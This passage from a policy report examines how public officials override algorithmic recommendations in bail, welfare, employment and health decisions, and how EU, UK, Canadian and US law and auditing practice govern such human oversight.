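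Staff at public bodies who complain about a tool may therefore still be following it. The finding applies most clearly to officials who have already read a recommendation, because the researchers showed the advice to every participant. The experiment provides little evidence about non-use. Officials who dislike a tool and don't have to open it may never see advice that could influence them.

The people who receive public money also have preferences about who allocates it. In Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2024), pairs of participants earned money through luck, effort and talent, then chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute it between them. The algorithm based its decisions on people's decisions in an earlier study. More than 64% of participants chose the algorithm. They did so whether or not the human decision-maker had information that could lead to favouritism,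 so fear of bias does not seem to explain the choice.

Participants were slightly more satisfied with a redistribution chosen by a person than with the same redistribution chosen by an algorithm. Their satisfaction depended mainly on how much they received and whether the result matched their idea of fairness. It fell most when the redistribution followed no recognisable principle of fairness.

Other research found the opposite preference in the initial choice. Chugunova and Luhan note that earlier studies found people particularly averse to algorithms in moral decisions. In further experiments, people preferred a human to allocate scarce resources even though they expected AI to be more impartial, but this preference reversed when researchers drew attention to human bias. The findings may differ because of what was at stake or how the researchers described the algorithm. A ministry therefore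 can't assume that the public will welcome or resist an algorithmic allocation of health money. Chugunova and Luhan's results suggest that it should at least be able to state the principle behind the allocation, whether a person or an algorithm makes it.

Paoli (2025), in *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions*, registered an experiment that comes closer than these studies to measuring how much effort people will make to change a decision they doubt. Reviewers see how a person or an AI system has divided money between two workers, but not whether the workers' original earnings reflected merit or luck. They can accept the division, or pay a small fee to find out and then revise it. Their position resembles that of an official who has to spend time on a file before she can justify an override.

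### Measuring overrides when some outcomes are missing

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer, whereas Angelova and colleagues, in their bail study, had to estimate how often detained defendants would have missed court or reoffended if released.

Because judges received cases almost at random, each judge's defendants with a given score should be equally risky on average. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants with the same score. The stricter judge releases 70, of whom 14 commit misconduct, and the more lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 do. Releasing 20 more people added 6 cases, so releasing the last 10 might add another 3, which puts the estimated risk for the whole group at 23%. The stricter judge's released defendants had a rate of only 20%, so she detained people who were riskier than average for their score, apparently using information that the score did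 not capture.

With an estimated risk for every score, researchers can compare each judge with the algorithm:

quality gap = m − a(r)

Here m is the misconduct rate among the people a judge released, r is the share she released, and a(r) is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. A positive gap means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

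In a second invented example, each judge has 100 low-score defendants with a 10% risk and 100 high-score defendants with a 30% risk, and releases half of the total:

| | Low-score defendants released | High-score defendants released | Cases of misconduct among the 100 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Judge who overrides at random | 80 | 20 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Judge with useful private information | 80 | 20 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

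Both judges override 40 of 200 recommendations, but one has a gap of +4 percentage points and the other a gap of −3. The calculation depends on the estimate for the high-score group, which is the least certain estimate because judges detain most people in that group. It also assumes that the judges differ only in whom they release, not, for instance, in how well they persuade people to return to court.

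About 90% of the real judges had a positive gap, and the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found that these 10% were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. They call this evidence suggestive, and it does not establish that training other judges to do the same would improve their overrides. An agency reviewing overrides could still check whether the official relied on a relevant fact missing from the data or on a striking detail that predicts little.

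The judges were trained officials making real decisions, so the finding is more relevant to public administration than most laboratory results. But the law gave them one aim and no fixed number of places to fill, whereas a caseworker who gives one jobseeker a place on a course may have to deny it to another, and may care about more than how many months jobseekers work. Evaluating her overrides would also require two estimates instead of one, because researchers can't observe how participants would have done without the course or how the others would have done with it. In the Colorado child protection trial, hospital records covered children whether or not the agency investigated, but Grimon and Mills still needed random assignment to find out whether the tool helped.

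An employment office could estimate whose overrides help clients find work by assigning clients to caseworkers at random and recording every recommendation alongside the caseworker's choice. Caseworkers would keep all their discretion, and the office could begin to make these estimates after a few years.

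## Rules on who makes the final decision

A ministry can let caseworkers decide freely whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation, require them to justify departing from it, require them to ask a supervisor first, or leave the decision to the software. Laws in Europe and North America mostly restrict decisions that software makes alone. They require that a person be able to intervene, but seldom require evidence that this helps.

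### Four ways to divide authority

When the algorithm only advises, officials can use everything they know about a client. But they may also ignore the advice, as Swiss caseworkers did, and people with the same needs may get different help from different offices.

A recommendation can also be a default that officials may override if they give written reasons. This makes treatment more consistent and gives auditors a record. But officials may accept bad recommendations to avoid the paperwork, as Polish clerks did with profiles that many offices considered useless.

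A stricter rule requires staff to follow the recommendation unless a supervisor approves an exception. Allegheny County used this rule for reports that its software labelled "mandatory" investigations. The supervisor can stop careless or biased exceptions, but may know less about the case than the staff member requesting one, and waiting for approval delays urgent cases.

Finally, the algorithm can make the decision, leaving the person affected to appeal. American states come close to this when they automatically refer unemployed people at the top of a list to compulsory services. Decisions are quick, and officials can't favour anyone. But people who may be ill, busy or unaware of their rights have to find the mistakes. Appeals also miss errors that give people too much. Someone wrongly denied home care may complain, but nobody complains about getting too many hours, and the person who should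 have had those hours never finds out.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and every wrong decision does equal harm.

| Division of authority | Wrong recommendations corrected | Sound recommendations wrongly changed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm advises | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Default, with reasons for leaving it | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Binding unless a supervisor agrees | 10 | 2 | 92 |
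| Algorithm decides, with appeals | 5 | 0 | 95 |

Here the default works best, because having to write reasons discourages 70 of the 90 mistaken changes and only 10 of the 60 useful ones. If officials free to reject the advice had wrongly changed only 20 sound recommendations, a purely advisory rule would have left 60 wrong decisions, fewer than any alternative. Few agencies know how many mistaken or useful changes their own staff make.

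### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court called this a prohibition in principle in its judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which means it applies even if the person never invokes it (CJEU, 2023).

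An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Public bodies will usually need such a law. The court held that the law must contain safeguards, including at least the person's right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, it also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

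Having a person sign every decision may not be enough for an agency to avoid these rules. Europe's data protection regulators wrote in guidance they revised in 2018 that token involvement does not count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. The SCHUFA judgment deals with another possible way to avoid the rules, in which one organisation calculates the score and another formally decides.

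A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The court reasoned that, on a narrower reading, nobody would have had to explain the result to OQ. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally would not know how the score worked.

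A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that whether a score is a decision depends on a finding of fact about how lenders use it. A court that applied the test to a public service would need similar evidence. Poland's profiles seem likely to count as decisions because clerks rarely changed them, but a high agreement rate alone doesn't prove that officials rely on a score. The best evidence would be what officials decide when they can't see the score.

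It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to an agency that calculates its own scores. The court was worried about a gap between the organisation that calculates a score and the one that uses it, and a single agency can't claim that another organisation holds the explanation. For such an agency, the question is usually whether the official is really involved in the decision. Either way, an agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 has a reason to have some overrides on record, whether or not they help anyone.

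Article 22 still applies unchanged, but the European Commission has proposed changing it. The Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that member states appeared to have removed this change from an early compromise text. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has also agreed a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

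### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design the software as well as how agencies use it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

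Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. It requires two people to separately verify a result only when the system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, and there are exceptions. This requirement does not cover a decision to withdraw someone's home care.

Awareness also does little to address some causes of deference. It would not have given Polish clerks more time or made them less afraid of their supervisors. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between developers and the organisations that use the systems. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides how many files each caseworker must finish in a week. A separate article of the Act does require agencies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority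 and support, and a regulator could reasonably interpret "support" to include time.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the categories, and examples from the European Commission show where it would draw the line:

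| What the system does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants for social housing by urgency and need | High-risk |
| Divides limited hours of home care among eligible people | High-risk |
| Flags benefit claims that a person then checks for fraud | High-risk |
| Suggests the support services that best fit a person, using anonymised data | Outside the category |
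| Identifies people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | Outside the category |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |

The guidelines are still a draft, so some of these answers may change. But the Commission clearly considers a system high-risk if it materially influences who gets the service, even when an official makes the final decision.

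Article 14 would still not cover several kinds of recommended allocation. England's health funding formula and Optima HIV divide money between areas or programmes and do not evaluate individuals. A tool like the Swiss one might also fall outside if it only suggested suitable courses, though probably not if the office used it to ration places. Poland's profiling may not have counted as AI, because officials chose its points and cutoffs by hand, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. An EU country could therefore use a crude points system to exclude a third of its unemployed people from regular programmes and have no duties under Article 14, but it would have to comply if it used a more accurate statistical model. Article 22 has no such gap, since it covers any automated processing of personal data.

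The oversight duty does not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it for benefits and health services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Systems already in use by that date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employment office that starts using a tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design would have more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied to it.

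The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people who worked with AI understood it well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on fully automated decisions inherited from the GDPR. Organisations may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people, if they inform those people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A public body can automate these only with explicit consent or with a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. The reform therefore changes less for health services than for a benefit that depends only on income.

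The British act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful instead of leaving that to the courts. These could require reviewers to spend a minimum time on each file or to have access to the underlying records.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they use a system to make or support an administrative decision. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, based on how much is at stake. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, while the software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower ones. The directive does not bind the provinces, which run most Canadian health care and social assistance.

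Sorting decisions by stakes is sensible because it saves officials' time for the ones that could do the most harm. But high stakes do not make people better at spotting a wrong recommendation. The department also answers the questionnaire about its own project, so it has some incentive to choose answers that lead to a lower level.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. This definition resembles the SCHUFA test because both depend on how much weight the decision-maker gives the output. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, suitable human oversight, and a way for people to appeal. An agency's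 chief AI officer can waive these practices in some circumstances. The memorandum does not cover states and counties acting under their own authority, so it does not apply to Allegheny County's child protection tool.

Rules for a particular programme are often more precise about who may depart from a recommendation. Oregon's legislators could move the funding line on the state's ranked list of health services but could not reorder the list. The federal health department interprets its regulations as allowing transplant hospitals, but not organ procurement organisations, to bypass a kidney ranking. Private Medicare plans may not end a patient's care based on a prediction alone.

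### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human input. He argues that all of them let a government use an algorithm it might otherwise have to give up, on the condition that a person is involved.

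Requiring a person to make the final decision protects the public only if that person can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't. If he is right, the rules make things worse, because legislators and the public stop scrutinising an algorithm once they believe somebody is overseeing it.

Rules that give an official the final say also change who gets the blame. When a recommendation harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who made the final decision, even though she did not choose the software, its objective or her workload.

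Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that the oversight it proposes works in practice. The public would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. An agency that could not produce the evidence would have to change the plan or drop it.

### What a person adds

One reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides accuracy. If an official and a computer would both refuse a woman's claim for home care, she still has an interest in explaining her situation to somebody who has to listen and give reasons. European law reflects this by listing the right to express one's point of view separately from the right to contest the decision.

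That is a good argument for a hearing, but not for a routine signature on every file, because a caseworker who approves refusals without meeting the claimants does not hear them. An appeal before an official with enough time and authority would serve the woman better, even if software made the original decision. But appealing has to be easy, or few people will do it.

Accountability can also extend beyond frontline staff. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, but only after a parliamentary inquiry into harm on a national scale. A clerk's mistake about one client is unlikely to get that kind of attention, so Green's worry about blame is most serious for ordinary errors.

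The other reply is that officials sometimes exercise useful oversight. Allegheny's staff investigated fewer of the cases that the software had labelled by mistake. In St. Louis, the households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing seemed to gain more than similar households would have. The Colorado trial is the best evidence, because it randomised families and measured injuries through hospital records. Teams with a risk score did not follow it more closely than teams without one, but the children in their cases did better.

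Green also has good evidence. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, and Swiss participants who could adjust predictions of test scores made the predictions slightly less accurate.

These cases differ largely in the information reviewers had. Staff in Colorado and Allegheny had facts that the model lacked or got wrong, and the Swiss participants did not. Such information isn't sufficient, since the judges may have had information from court that the algorithm lacked, and most of them still did worse. But without it, there is little reason to expect a reviewer to help. Green is therefore right that a law should not assume people can oversee an algorithm. The evidence does not support the broader claim that they can't, but his demand for proof before adoption makes sense either way.

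### Testing staff and software together

A test of the software alone cannot supply that proof, because it doesn't reveal what staff will do with the results.

An agency can test a tool's effect by providing it for some staff or cases and withholding it for others, as the Swiss and Colorado trials did. It needs to decide in advance which outcome matters, and it should measure that outcome as well as how often staff agree with the tool. The trial should also use the real service's working conditions, because clerks with ten minutes per client may behave differently from volunteers with an hour.

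A good trial result can stop holding true as experienced staff retire. Repeating the trial on a small scale every few years would detect this and keep some staff in practice at deciding without the score.

### Recording and auditing overrides

A basic record of an override contains the recommendation as the official saw it, the final decision, and the reason they differ. The agency also needs to know whether the official opened the recommendation, or it will confuse overriding a recommendation with not using it. It should keep every version of the data behind a score, with the time of each change, so that auditors can check whether staff overrode the score by changing the answers used to calculate it.

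A useful override form would also have separate options for a fact missing from the data, an error in the data, a lack of available places, and disagreement with the algorithm's aim. A catch-all "other" code, like the one in the kidney system, can hide the reasons auditors most need to see.

Requiring reviewers to give reasons takes time, and requiring reasons only when they depart from a recommendation makes it easier to accept a bad one. Suppose a reviewer has 60 files a day and needs two minutes to explain a decision. Explaining every decision would take two hours. If she departs from six recommendations, explaining only those would take 12 minutes, but each departure would take her two minutes longer than accepting. The agency could instead ask for reasons in a random fifth of files, whatever she decided. That would take 24 minutes and remove the incentive to accept, but the agency would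 not get the reasons for most overrides. It could use random requests where it fears that reviewers defer too much to the algorithm, and ask about every departure where it fears carelessness or favouritism.

A log shows only what officials did, so an audit has to compare outcomes. This requires a lot of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, when about half of clients find work, an employment office needs roughly

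16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600

clients in each group. The typical caseworker in the Swiss trial advised 163 people in about seven months. If she overrode a fifth of the recommendations, she would need nearly 30 years to supply 1,600 overrides. Audits of this kind can judge a policy or a large office, but they can seldom judge one caseworker, and managers should not use a year's results to reward or punish her.

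A suitable comparison group is harder to find, because clients whose recommendations officials override differ from other clients. Where either choice would be acceptable, an office could ask caseworkers to register each override they want, then decide at random whether it takes effect. The difference in average outcomes between cases where the override took effect and cases where it did not would estimate the average value of an override. No agency should do this when a child may be in danger. In the EU, an office that enforced a recommendation against its caseworker's wishes might also be making an automated decision, which would need a legal basis under Article 22 of the GDPR.

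Auditors should also check whether officials treat racial groups differently when they make exceptions, as Kentucky's judges did. European agencies have often lacked a clear right to use ethnicity data for such checks. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, organisations that use AI systems may now process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendments also recognise that the bias may come from the organisation's own actions.

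### Changing the objective

If officials keep departing from recommendations for the same reason, the agency should consider changing the algorithm to address that reason. For example, a kidney ranking could take biopsy results into account, and the Swiss system could have included the number of available places as a constraint.

If a developer retrained the Swiss model to imitate caseworkers whose goals differed from the law's, she would be adopting those goals without a vote in parliament, and she could also build the caseworkers' prejudices into the model. An agency should therefore compare the outcomes of overrides before retraining a model on them, and refer disputes about the aim to whoever has the authority to set it.

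England's health service followed a procedure close to this one in 2012, when its board rejected a funding formula because of concerns about unmet need and ordered a review. The board adopted a revised formula a year later.
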